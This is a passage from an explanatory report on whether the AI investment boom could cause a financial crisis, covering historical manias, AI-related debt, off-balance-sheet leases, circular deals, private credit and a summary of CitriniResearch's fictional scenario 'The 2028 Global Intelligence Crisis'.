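A crash can also spread without any debt, because people who lose money on shares spend less. This matters more in 2026 than it did in 1845, since ordinary American households now hold much more of their wealth in shares. The railway precedent also becomes less reassuring as AI companies borrow more. The big technology companies financed the early years mostly from their own cash, so their shareholders would have borne the losses from a bust. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect the companies to rely increasingly on debt,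 but judge the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

### The comparison by the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared the AI boom with four earlier ones in *Progress and peril*, the first chapter of its June 2026 annual report. The earlier booms were in canals in the 1830s, British railways, electrification in the late 1920s and dot-com companies. The BIS argues that in each boom, a real technological breakthrough attracted more money than its commercial returns could justify. Investment eventually fell and the economy went into recession.

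The recessions varied widely in severity, though. American output fell by more than a quarter after 1929, when thousands of banks failed, and by less than half a percent in 2001. State governments had borrowed to build many American canals, and several defaulted in the early 1840s. The BIS list is good evidence that a useful technology can attract too much investment, but much weaker evidence about how bad the aftermath would be.

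A chart in the same chapter shows how fast investment grew in each boom, as a multiple of its level in the starting year. The lines aren't directly comparable, because the one for AI covers only the capital spending of hyperscalers, while the one for the railways covers all investment in Britain, including houses and factories. If spending on a new technology quadruples from 10 to 40 while other investment stays at 90, total investment rises only from 100 to 130. Charting technology spending for AI but total investment for the railways would therefore make AI look far more extreme even if the two booms were identical. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) nevertheless took the report to show that AI has dwarfed the railways and the internet.

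The railway boom was much larger than the AI boom relative to the size of the economy. Odlyzko put its cost at the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion for the United States in 2012, or between a quarter and a third of a year's output. The four largest hyperscalers' capital spending from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.35 trillion, less than 5% of a year's American output. Adding the roughly $3 trillion they and others have promised to spend would bring the total to around 14%. The AI boom has grown very quickly, but it would have to continue for years to match the railways.

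### Do manias pay for the future?

The economist Carlota Perez takes a more hopeful view of such episodes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution since the 1770s into two periods. During "installation", financiers chase quick profits and overinvest in new infrastructure until a crash stops them. During "deployment", ordinary businesses learn to use this infrastructure, and the benefits spread widely if governments reform finance and other institutions to suit the new economy. She considers the mania useful because it funds networks that cautious investors would have built slowly or not at all.

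The railways fit the first half of Perez's theory well, since investors lost their money but Britain kept the lines. Britain could have had a better network for less money, however. Campbell cites the historian Mark Casson, who found that rival companies had duplicated many routes. The dot-com case fits less well, because American productivity sped up before the crash and slowed down a few years after it, when the long period of deployment should have been starting. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point. That may be right, but her theory is hard to test if a turning point can last most of a decade.

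A further problem with AI is that much of the money goes into things that don't last. A railway embankment can carry trains for more than a century, and fibre laid in 1999 was still useful decades later. On the estimates given earlier, AI chips may be obsolete within two to six years, and heavy use also wears them out. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that a glut of cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers much, because established companies could afford the latest ones.

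In the estimate cited in the previous section, David Cahn treats chips as about half the cost of a data centre. If a company spends $50 billion on chips that last five years and $50 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 25, and each loses value evenly, then $40 billion of the $100 billion is left after five years. A railway that cost the same and lasted 50 years would still be worth $90 billion. The true figure for data centres is probably lower, since servers and cooling equipment also age.

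The remaining buildings could still be valuable, because those with a working grid connection are scarce and their owners could fill them with new chips. Ari Peskoe, who studies electricity law at Harvard, told the Bulletin that new power plants could serve other customers if there were enough demand, and that long-distance transmission lines would be useful under many conditions. But he said most of the local equipment that connects a data centre to the grid would be unnecessary if the data centre closed. Households and small businesses might have to pay for it through their electricity bills.

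Short-lived equipment can still bring lasting productivity gains. The office computers of the late 1990s were obsolete within about five years, but output per hour kept rising because firms had learned how to use them and thought it worth buying replacements. The same could happen with AI if customers will pay enough to replace the chips. After a railway crash, a company could run trains for years on track its shareholders had already paid for, but AI users would have much less time before someone had to invest again.

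### The booms that history leaves out

All of these comparisons begin with technologies that succeeded. Nobody looks for productivity gains from the Latin American mining boom of the 1820s, because British investors got almost nothing for their money and the boom left no famous network behind. Perez classes technologies as revolutionary because they changed the economy, so they were likely to have remained useful after a crash. Their record is informative about AI only for someone who already believes that AI belongs on the list.

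Histories of booms can also leave out the ones that ended well. Odlyzko points out that Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, a standard history of the subject, deliberately excludes expansions that didn't end in a financial crisis. Someone who reads only books like this will naturally conclude that booms end in disaster.

The British railway boom of the 1830s is the best counterexample. Investors committed more than 8% of a year's national output at its height and eventually spent about twice that. Share prices collapsed, but the companies kept building through a depression and several years of tight credit. In January 1840, a large group of railways, excluding the three best-placed lines, had cost their shareholders £18.0 million and were worth £14.9 million on the market. But traffic grew, and by the mid-1840s the lines were paying good dividends. By the end of 1843, an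 investor who had bought one share in the London and South Western Railway and paid for every later call and share offer had spent £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. That success helped persuade people to invest in the much larger boom that followed.

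## How does a fall in AI valuations become a credit problem?

Suppose a company buys a data centre for $10 billion, using $2 billion of its own money (equity) and borrowing the other $8 billion (leverage). If the data centre's value falls 30%, to $7 billion, the company's $2 billion is gone and the lenders are owed $1 billion more than they could recover by selling the property. A company that had paid entirely in cash would have lost $3 billion but would have no lenders to default on.

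The indebted owner can keep paying its lenders as long as tenants' rent covers the interest, which at 6.5% is $520 million a year. The risk of default rises if the rent falls too, or when the loan comes due. A new lender willing to finance 80% of the data centre's value would now offer only $5.6 billion, so the owner would have to find another $2.4 billion to repay the old loan. An owner who can't raise that money will default, even if the data centre is fully rented.

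Share prices matter for much the same reason when a company pays its debts by selling new shares or taking out new loans, because it then depends on investors' confidence. A company that pays its debts out of its earnings can ignore its share price for years.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The economist Hyman Minsky classified borrowers by where they get the money for their debt payments. A hedge borrower can pay the interest and repay the original loan out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one comes due. A Ponzi borrower can't cover even the interest and has to borrow more or sell assets.

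For example, three companies each owe $100 million at 8% interest, due in five years. After other costs, the first earns $30 million a year, so it can pay its $8 million of interest and save enough to repay the loan. The second earns $10 million a year, so it can pay the interest but will have saved only $10 million by the due date. The third earns $3 million a year, which is $5 million less than its interest.

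Despite the name, a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense may be honest, and many young companies are in this position before their first profit. He argued that long periods of calm encourage lenders to accept weaker borrowers. The economy then drifts from hedge borrowing towards speculative and Ponzi borrowing, until a modest rise in interest rates or fall in asset prices is enough to cause defaults.

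Most hyperscalers are still hedge borrowers. In *天量资本开支的“来源*, the Chinese journalist 鲍 (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that their debt minus cash averages 0.5 times their yearly earnings, against 1.8 times for American companies outside finance. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta recently had negative free cash flow because they were building so much, not because they had trouble paying existing lenders.

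AI laboratories are closer to the Ponzi end. Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, notes that they have promised billions to data-centre operators, who have borrowed against those promises. The laboratories have no profits, so they can keep paying only while investors keep funding them. *AI崩盘终极推演*, 董's Chinese summary of Perkins's October 2026 report, lists them among the most vulnerable companies, along with smaller cloud companies, construction and equipment suppliers, and Oracle. A laboratory can leave this group if its revenue grows fast enough, and Anthropic's $81 billion share sale has given it more time.

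Perkins concludes, in line with Minsky's thinking, that slower growth in AI spending would be enough to cause trouble, even if spending didn't fall. A laboratory that lost $10 billion last year and expects to lose $20 billion this year will run out of money if investors offer it only another $10 billion.

### Hyperscaler bonds

In 2024, hyperscalers issued less than 1% of the world's investment-grade bonds, the ones rating agencies consider fairly safe. They now issue 10%, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). In the narrower market of investment-grade bonds from companies outside finance, the US Federal Reserve found that borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of the bonds issued in 2026, up from under 6% in 2023 (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). Total debt issued for this purpose passed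 $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

Few analysts expect a hyperscaler to default, but investors who lend so much to one industry may demand higher interest from all borrowers if that industry disappoints them. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* found that when American share prices fall, the extra interest that companies pay above the government's rate tends to rise, especially for riskier companies. A supermarket chain with no connection to AI that has to replace a $1 billion loan at a rate two percentage points higher pays another $20 million a year.

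### Debts that don't appear on the balance sheet

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can take on most of a borrower's obligations without reporting the debt:

1. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture called Beignet. Blue Owl took 80% and Meta kept 20%.
2. Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds to finance the data centre.
3. Meta signed a four-year lease that starts in 2029 and that it can renew for up to 20 years. The rent is meant to repay the bondholders.
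4. Meta promised to make up the bondholders' shortfall if it leaves early.

Perkins puts the cost of the project at $30 billion, so debt covers about 90% of it. A fall of just over 10% in the data centre's value would wipe out the equity. Bondholders accepted so little equity because of Meta's promise, and in practice they are lending to Meta. If Meta left when Beignet still owed $20 billion and the site could be sold for only $8 billion, Meta might have to pay the remaining $12 billion. Meta would probably want to leave only if AI had fallen short of expectations, which is also when such a site would be hardest to sell.

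Meta recorded no liability for this promise because it considered payment unlikely, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis described in 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*. The lease doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet yet either, because American accounting rules don't count a lease as a liability until the tenant can use the property. Splitting the 20 years into four-year terms also reduces the amount that will appear later. The rating agencies Fitch and Moody's leave out leases that haven't started, while S&P includes those it considers equivalent to debt.

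The Hyperion bonds had an A+ rating and a yield of 6.58% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Their yield rose from a low of 5.65% in the autumn of 2025 to about 6.95% in August 2026. That rise would cut the price of an ordinary 20-year bond paying 6.58% a year by about 13%. The Hyperion bonds would have fallen somewhat less because they repay some of the principal before they mature, but bondholders can still lose money this way years before anyone misses a payment. Analysts attributed part of the change to a general rise in government bond yields, so it isn't clear evidence of doubts about Meta.

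The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated in November that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments by the middle of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The eight were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. The ECB called their promises to use other owners' data centres and chips "debt-like in economic terms", because the owners borrow against those promises. A few days earlier, the Federal Reserve had counted over $3 trillion of commitments at seven companies. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' debt.

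Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's figure from company filings and found that most of it consists of the companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4%. The largest guarantee is Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which Nvidia would have to pay only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. Neither the $3 trillion total nor the $4 trillion total is a hidden debt that the companies owe today.

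The Federal Reserve also adds up future payments without discounting them. Twenty annual rent payments of $5 billion count as $100 billion, but at a 6% discount rate they are worth about $57 billion today. A company that has ordered $20 billion of chips will receive the chips in return, although they may be hard to resell in a bust.

The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, the debt from the building programme would gradually appear on balance sheets, and the companies' leverage and credit ratings would worsen. The leases will appear there as they start even if AI does well, so the effect on leverage and ratings depends on whether earnings have grown by then.

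### Loans to smaller cloud companies

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. They carry more debt and earn less than hyperscalers, and Perkins reports that some pay interest of up to 15%. At that rate, a $1 billion loan costs $150 million a year in interest, compared with $60 million at 6%.

Lenders usually have a claim on the chips if the company fails to pay, but chips lose value quickly. Suppose a neocloud borrows $800 million to help buy $1 billion of chips. It repays the loan in equal parts over eight years, while the chips lose $200 million of value each year. After three years, even if everything goes to plan, it still owes $500 million and the chips are worth $400 million. If a glut of computing power halves rental prices, the company's income and the value of the chips fall together.

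Chipmakers sometimes reassure lenders by guaranteeing the future value of the chips, which shifts some of the loan's risk from the lender to the chipmaker. In a glut, a chipmaker would have to pay out on its guarantees while its sales were falling and used chips were competing with its new ones.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that has promised to buy from it. For example, a chipmaker might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI laboratory that agrees to buy $15 billion of chips. The laboratory then has to find only another $5 billion. Investors who look only at the order might overestimate demand for chips.

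*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future purchases. The funding equals roughly two-thirds of the promised purchases, though some of it will go to other expenses. Stan reported that the companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promised purchases.

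The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", where an investor's losses tend to happen at the same time. If the laboratory in the example runs short of customers, it may cancel $5 billion of its order. The chipmaker's shares in the laboratory would also lose value, as would any loans it has made to the laboratory. Lichtenberg noted that Alphabet and Amazon record gains as "other income" when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, so a fall in Anthropic's valuation would reduce their reported profits even if their own businesses hadn't changed.

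Suppliers often finance their customers. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, for example, and that doesn't mean the demand isn't real. The $300 billion of equity is also safer for the financial system than the $650 billion of debt, because a company can't default on its shares. Investors should worry if too little money comes from outside the circle. Perkins cites BIS research that more than 55% of investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. He also says that about 1% of customers provide roughly 80% of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these customers are loss-making start-ups. If he is right, even some sales outside the circular deals depend on investors' money.

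The arrangements are also hard to check. The BIS warns that companies disclose little about the terms, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. A lender who expects to recover 70% of a loan by seizing chips would recover much less if two other lenders had a claim on the same chips.

### Why the costs arrive late

A company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use it, instead of recording it all in the year it pays. This is called depreciation, and it starts only when the data centre opens. For example, $5 billion of chips that last five years and a $5 billion building that lasts 25 lead to $1.2 billion of depreciation a year.

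Suppose a company earns $4 billion a year and is building three of these data centres. Its profits look healthy throughout construction, even though it has spent $30 billion. Once all three open, depreciation reduces its profit by $3.6 billion a year. If the new sites only cover their running costs, the company's annual profit falls to $400 million.

The chipmaker, meanwhile, reports its sale as soon as it delivers the chips. For a while the seller records revenue and the buyer records no corresponding cost, so the AI industry's combined profits look best when it is building fastest. Multi-year leases have a similar effect, since AI laboratories don't record them as costs until the data centres are running. Perkins compares this with the "teaser rates" on American mortgages before 2008, which were low for the first few years and then rose sharply. He thinks the finances of some AI companies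 could look completely different within twelve months as more sites open.

Depreciation can't cause a default by itself, because the company has already spent the money. But it lowers profits, which can push down the share price and the credit rating, and both would hurt a company that needs new funding. The delay in recording these costs also makes low price-to-earnings ratios, such as Nvidia's 18, a little less reassuring, because the earnings come from purchases that customers have paid for but not yet recorded as costs.

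### Private credit and life insurers

Many private-credit funds lend money borrowed from banks as well as money raised from investors. According to the BIS, direct-lending funds, the largest group, have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Several funds often lend to the same software company, so one default could cause losses at all of them.

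This market is vulnerable in both the overpayment scenario and the displacement scenario. Data-centre developers may fail to repay their loans if AI earns too little, while software companies that borrowed from the same funds may lose customers to AI if it works very well. In CitriniResearch's fictional scenario, the credit crisis starts in this market, with loan defaults in 2027.

Life insurers hold private credit because they collect premiums decades before they have to pay claims, so they can wait for a loan to mature in exchange for higher interest. But they have little capital relative to their assets. An insurer with $100 billion of assets might expect to owe its customers $92 billion. If $15 billion of those assets is in private credit and the loans lose a fifth of their value, the insurer loses $3 billion, and its capital falls from $8 billion to $5 billion. It can still pay every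 claim, but it may sell riskier bonds to satisfy its regulator, which would push down prices for other investors. Vamvakidis and Wu worry that insurers and pension funds increasingly use the same asset managers and might all sell at once.

In May 2026, the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit. Direct losses at euro area financial institutions were limited, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Losses were larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, once the simulation included falling prices for shares, high-yield bonds and riskier loans. This fits the example above, in which the original loss is manageable but the sales that follow spread it.

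### The withdrawals of 2026

Some private-credit funds let investors withdraw money every quarter even though their loans run for years. To manage this, they limit withdrawals, often to about 5% of the fund. If investors in a $10 billion fund with that limit ask for $1.2 billion, the fund pays $500 million. Each investor gets about 42 cents per dollar requested and has to wait for the rest.

Investors began to test these limits in earnest in 2026. Signs of trouble in private lending had been growing since mid-2025, and the war in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices and interest rates. By April, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had restricted withdrawals, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks*. The BIS reported in June that some funds had sold assets to return more money than their contracts required. The restrictions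 were still in place in November, when the Federal Reserve found that investors were still taking out more than they put in.

No wider crisis followed. In April, the IMF had judged that the mismatch between quick withdrawals and hard-to-sell loans was limited to this kind of fund, and events so far support that view. The limits worked as intended, since funds didn't have to sell every loan at any price. But they also give investors a reason to request withdrawals early and to request more than they want. An investor who wants $100 and expects to receive 42% of the request has to ask for about $240. The episode took place while the economy was growing and AI investment was still rising, so it doesn't show how well the limits would work during an AI bust.

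A bust could also put pressure on the funds through their borrowers. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that many funds have promised to lend to companies on demand. In a squeeze, those companies would probably draw on their credit lines just as investors were asking for their money back.

### Investors who borrow to buy shares

A fall in share prices can also cause a credit problem directly, through investors who bought with borrowed money. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of savings and a $50 loan from a broker, who requires the investor's stake to be at least 40% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 30%, they are worth $70 and the investor's stake is $20, or about 29%. To get back to 40%, the investor has to sell $20 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan. If many investors sell for this reason, prices fall further and more of them have to sell.

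Stan reported that hedge funds' gross share positions and investors' loans from brokers together equal about 15% of the yearly output of advanced economies. This overstates the borrowing, because a gross position includes shares that a fund bought with its clients' own money. But the Federal Reserve found that hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since its records began in 2013, with a small number of funds responsible for much of it. According to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*, Tobias Adrian, who heads the IMF department that monitors financial markets, said he was most worried about leverage "by the borrowers" and "by the investors".

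### How the money could stop

The BIS describes how these channels could work together. Hyperscalers believe that only a few companies will dominate AI, so each spends heavily to be one of them, even though they can't all win. If returns disappoint, lenders and shareholders may suddenly refuse to provide more money. Hyperscalers would then cut their spending, and engineering and construction companies, many of which have weak finances, would lose their main customers and struggle to repay their loans.

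Lenders who have lost money on data centres may become more cautious about lending to anyone. Private-credit funds now lend to many small and medium-sized companies, which employ a large share of workers. A lender could refuse to renew a loan to a packaging company with 200 employees, even though the company's sales haven't changed. Banks might suffer too, because they lend to the funds and have ties to the same insurers. A rise in interest rates to fight inflation could set off the same sequence without bad news about AI.

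Zhang Tao, a BIS official, told the South China Morning Post that such a correction could be much faster than earlier banking crises because so many parts of the financial system are connected (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). That seems likely for hedge funds and people who borrow from brokers, since their lenders can demand cash within a day, but less likely for a pension scheme that has locked up its money in a data centre for ten years.

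### The case for containment

Hyperscalers would probably survive because much of their spending is optional. If they stopped building data centres, they would soon have more cash, though their leases and orders would limit how quickly they could stop. The cuts would protect bondholders of companies such as Microsoft, but they would also reduce suppliers' income and could put some builders out of business.

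Long-term funding is another reason for optimism. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB conference, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are a better source of money for data centres than banks, whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. A pension fund that won't need its money for 20 years can wait out a slump in prices. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which manages private credit and was one of the firms that restricted withdrawals, so the argument suits his employer. It is still sound, but it is weaker for the chips, which will be obsolete long before the 20 years are up.

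Banks seem able to absorb direct losses. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though losses could reach them through funds and insurers. American banks are more exposed. The largest have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles and electricity companies connected with AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Their losses could be far smaller. If a tenth of that money went to borrowers who defaulted and the banks recovered half, they would lose $50 billion. The Federal Reserve considers the banking system sound, with capital near its historical high.

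The IMF is a little more cautious about banks worldwide. In its adverse stress test, which isn't specifically about AI, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF has also become more worried about AI lending. In April it called the risk to financial stability from circular financing modest, but by October it counted an AI correction among the three main dangers to markets.

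Perkins expects central banks to limit the damage. He thinks the Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut interest rates, as it did in 2001, and that cheaper loans would revive housing and other parts of the economy. Vamvakidis and Wu think governments and central banks have much less room than they used to, because public debt is high and inflation is rising again. Major central banks were already raising rates in the autumn of 2026. A bust would reduce inflation, and they could then cut rates, but they might hesitate for months if energy prices were still climbing, and weak borrowers with loans coming due might fail before the cuts came.

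### Limits on leverage

The IMF wants regulators to limit leverage in AI, private credit and other lending outside banks, and to reduce the mismatch between long loans and quick withdrawals. It suggests capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposure to these sectors. A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money. If a bank had made the whole $8 billion loan in the opening example and funded 8% of it this way, it would have $640 million to absorb a $1 billion loss. At 12.5%, it would have enough to cover the loss. A concentration requirement would cap the bank's total lending to the sector, so that losses in one industry couldn't make the bank fail.

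Stricter rules for banks might send more borrowers to private-credit funds, which is one reason the IMF wants limits on those funds too. Such limits are harder to enforce because supervisors know less about the funds and have fewer powers over them. Lenders could protect themselves most directly by demanding more equity. If the owner of the $10 billion data centre had put in $3 billion instead of $2 billion, the lenders would have lost nothing when its value fell 30%. Developers would build fewer data centres on those terms, and their shareholders would bear more of the losses, as railway shareholders did in the 1840s after Parliament limited how much the companies could borrow.

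## What happens in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"?

In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a credit crisis starts while AI companies are thriving. CitriniResearch, an American investment research firm, published the scenario on February 22, 2026, as a memo dated June 30, 2028. The memo recounts two years of layoffs, defaults and falling share prices, and includes invented headlines from Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times.

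The firm's founder, James van Geelen, is a former paramedic who had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). The idea for the memo came from Alap Shah, chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management, who also wrote two companion essays. He asked what would happen if AI optimists were right and this turned out to be bad for markets. Bloomberg suggested that the memo had helped cause that week's fall in share prices (*Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore*, 2026).

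The main events in the story are:

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Companies use coding agents to win discounts from software suppliers |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 peaks near 8,000, and threatened firms cut staff and buy more AI |
| Early 2027 | Shopping agents begin to remove middlemen's fees |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Software companies start to default on their loans |
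| November 2027 | Life insurers come under pressure and markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and lenders doubt prime mortgages |

CitriniResearch invented everything after February 2026, but several steps start from real companies, loans and statistics.

### Software companies and middlemen lose their pricing power

The story begins with coding agents, which are AI programs that can write and test software with little supervision. By late 2025, a competent developer can use one to copy the main features of a business software product within weeks. Customers can win a discount just by threatening to build a copy. In one anecdote, a salesperson expects a large customer to accept a 5% price increase, but the customer threatens to replace the product and renews at a 30% discount. On a $500,000 contract, the seller would receive $350,000 a year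 instead of the expected $525,000.

Software companies also lose revenue when their customers lay people off, because many charge per user. A client that cuts 1,500 of its 10,000 office workers cancels 1,500 licences. In October 2026, this slows growth at ServiceNow, a real company whose software manages office tasks. Its shares fall 18%, and it lays off 15% of its staff and spends the savings on AI. Other threatened companies do the same. CitriniResearch contrasts them with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted new technology and slowly lost their customers. Cutting costs makes sense for each company, but together the cuts leave many former employees with less to spend.

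Coding agents had improved a great deal by February 2026, and investors had already sold software shares heavily, but the negotiation and ServiceNow's results are fictional.

In early 2027, AI shopping agents become common. They compare prices, renegotiate subscriptions and look for cheaper insurance without waiting for instructions. Companies that profited from their customers' habits or impatience have to charge less. In large cities, the commission for a home buyer's estate agent drops from at least 2.5% of the price to under 1%. To avoid the card fees of 2% to 3% that shops pay, shopping agents use stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In April 2027, Mastercard reports slower growth in purchases, and its shares drop 9% the next day.

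The fees in this part of the scenario are real, but the speed at which people hand their shopping over to AI is invented. In the scenario, the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. Customers keep the money that middlemen lose, so lower fees alone don't necessarily reduce total spending. The lower fees do harm in the scenario because middlemen respond as ServiceNow did, by replacing staff with AI.

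### How the layoffs cause a recession

One of the displaced workers was a senior product manager at Salesforce, another software company, earning $180,000 a year in 2025. After losing her job and searching for six months, she drives for Uber and earns $45,000. She has to cut her spending, and she adds to the competition for driving jobs, which lowers pay for existing drivers.

Well-paid people who lose their jobs use their savings to keep up their spending for two or three quarters. Those who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy has shrunk for two quarters in a row. That summer, new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000, the most since April 2020.

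CitriniResearch estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurant meals, by 3% to 4%. It also assumes that white-collar workers do about 75% of this spending. If 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. To reach 3% to 4%, the other 98% would have to cut back by about 2% to 3.4%, or the layoffs would have to hit the best-paid workers hardest. Both are possible, but the estimate relies heavily on cutbacks by people who still have their jobs.

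The memo attributes more than half of American consumer spending to the top 10% of earners. The best estimate at the time was close to this, at 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Moody's Analytics, which produced that estimate, later changed how it accounts for taxes and put the share at 45.8% for 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *K-Shaped Economy's Statistic Problems* (2026). The revision barely affects the argument, since a 10% cut in these households' spending would reduce total spending by 4.6% rather than 5%. It matters more that the top 10% includes business owners and retired people with large investments, who have no salary to lose.

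AI layoffs had only just begun when the memo came out. In the first quarter of 2026, American employers attributed 27,645 job cuts to AI, more than to any other cause, according to *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring living standards. At that rate, they would attribute about 276,000 cuts to AI in the ten quarters to June 2028. But the memo's 10.2% unemployment rate means about 17 million Americans are out of work, roughly 10 million more than at the start of 2026. Employers' figures miss workers who leave and are not replaced, and people who lose their jobs because customers are spending less. Even if the true number were five times as high, AI would account for only about 1.4 million lost jobs, so layoffs would have to speed up enormously to match the scenario.

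### "Ghost GDP"

In the story, productivity, or output per hour, grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, also keeps rising at first. The memo uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

Suppose an AI agent takes over the product manager's work for $200 a month, the price in the memo. Her employer produces as much as before, but it pays an AI supplier $2,400 a year instead of paying her $180,000. She used to spend much of her salary in shops and restaurants. The company now keeps the $177,600 it saves, and in the story, companies put their record profits into more computing power.

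The term "ghost GDP" fits the beginning of the story better than the end. Once shops and restaurants lose enough customers, they produce less, and GDP falls too. By mid-2027, companies can't sell as much as they could produce, which is a more ordinary economic problem.

Labour's share of GDP, the part that goes to workers, falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Over the previous fifty years it had fallen from 64% to 56%. In an economy the size of America's, roughly $30 trillion a year, that drop moves about $3 trillion a year from workers to the owners of companies and other assets.

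### Why the decline doesn't stop by itself

CitriniResearch describes the crisis in its scenario as "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, by contrast, the original problem eventually corrects itself. If builders have put up too many houses, for example, they stop building, interest rates fall, and cheaper mortgages bring buyers back.

In the story, companies respond to weak sales by spending more on AI rather than less, because AI is a way to cut costs. The memo gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but the two costs together have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. If its sales drop again, it has a reason to replace more employees.

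This is a plausible account of why a single company would keep replacing staff. The effect on the whole economy also depends on what happens to the $30 million that the employees no longer receive. Half of it goes to AI suppliers and half stays with the company, and either could spend it. Economists disagree about how much they would spend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities accused the essay's writers of not understanding basic macroeconomics.

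AI suppliers prosper throughout. Nvidia reports record revenue, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC runs its factories at more than 95% of capacity, and hyperscalers spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. Taiwan and South Korea do well because their economies depend on this spending. India suffers because it exports more than $200 billion of IT services a year, and its programmers cost less than American ones but more than AI agents. The rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months.

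The memo doesn't give the share prices of these successful suppliers, so the source of the 38% drawdown is unclear. If AI suppliers made up 30% of the S&P 500 and kept their value, the other shares would have to fall by an average of 54%. If they fell less than that, the suppliers' shares must have dropped too, despite their record revenue.

### From software loans to a market crash

Many software companies in the story belong to private-equity firms, which bought them largely with borrowed money. The main example is Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. In reality, the investment firms Hellman & Friedman and Permira bought Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022. They used the largest loan ever based on annual recurring revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Financings in Zendesk’s US$10.2 Billion Acquisition* (2022). Lenders usually base the size of a loan on a company's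 profit, but in this kind of loan they base it on subscription revenue and rely on customers to keep renewing.

In September 2027, Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan because AI agents now solve customers' problems without its software. Lenders value the $5 billion debt at 58 cents on the dollar, which implies a loss of $2.1 billion. The real loan was a little smaller. Zendesk borrowed $3.75 billion for the buyout and could draw on at least $1.1 billion more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Led Group Provides $5 Billion of Debt for Zendesk* (2022). If Zendesk still owed only the $3.75 billion, its lenders would lose about $1.6 billion.

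Lenders were still making loans like this in 2026, despite growing concern about software. Blue Owl led a group that lent $1.4 billion for the purchase of OneStream, a software company valued at $6.4 billion, according to Private Equity Wire's *Private credit backs Hg’s OneStream take-private with $1.4bn loan*. OneStream could borrow another $850 million, which would bring its debt to about 35% of its value, compared with almost half at Zendesk. Its value would then have to fall by roughly two-thirds before it no longer covered the debt, so newer loans on these terms would be much safer than the one in the story.

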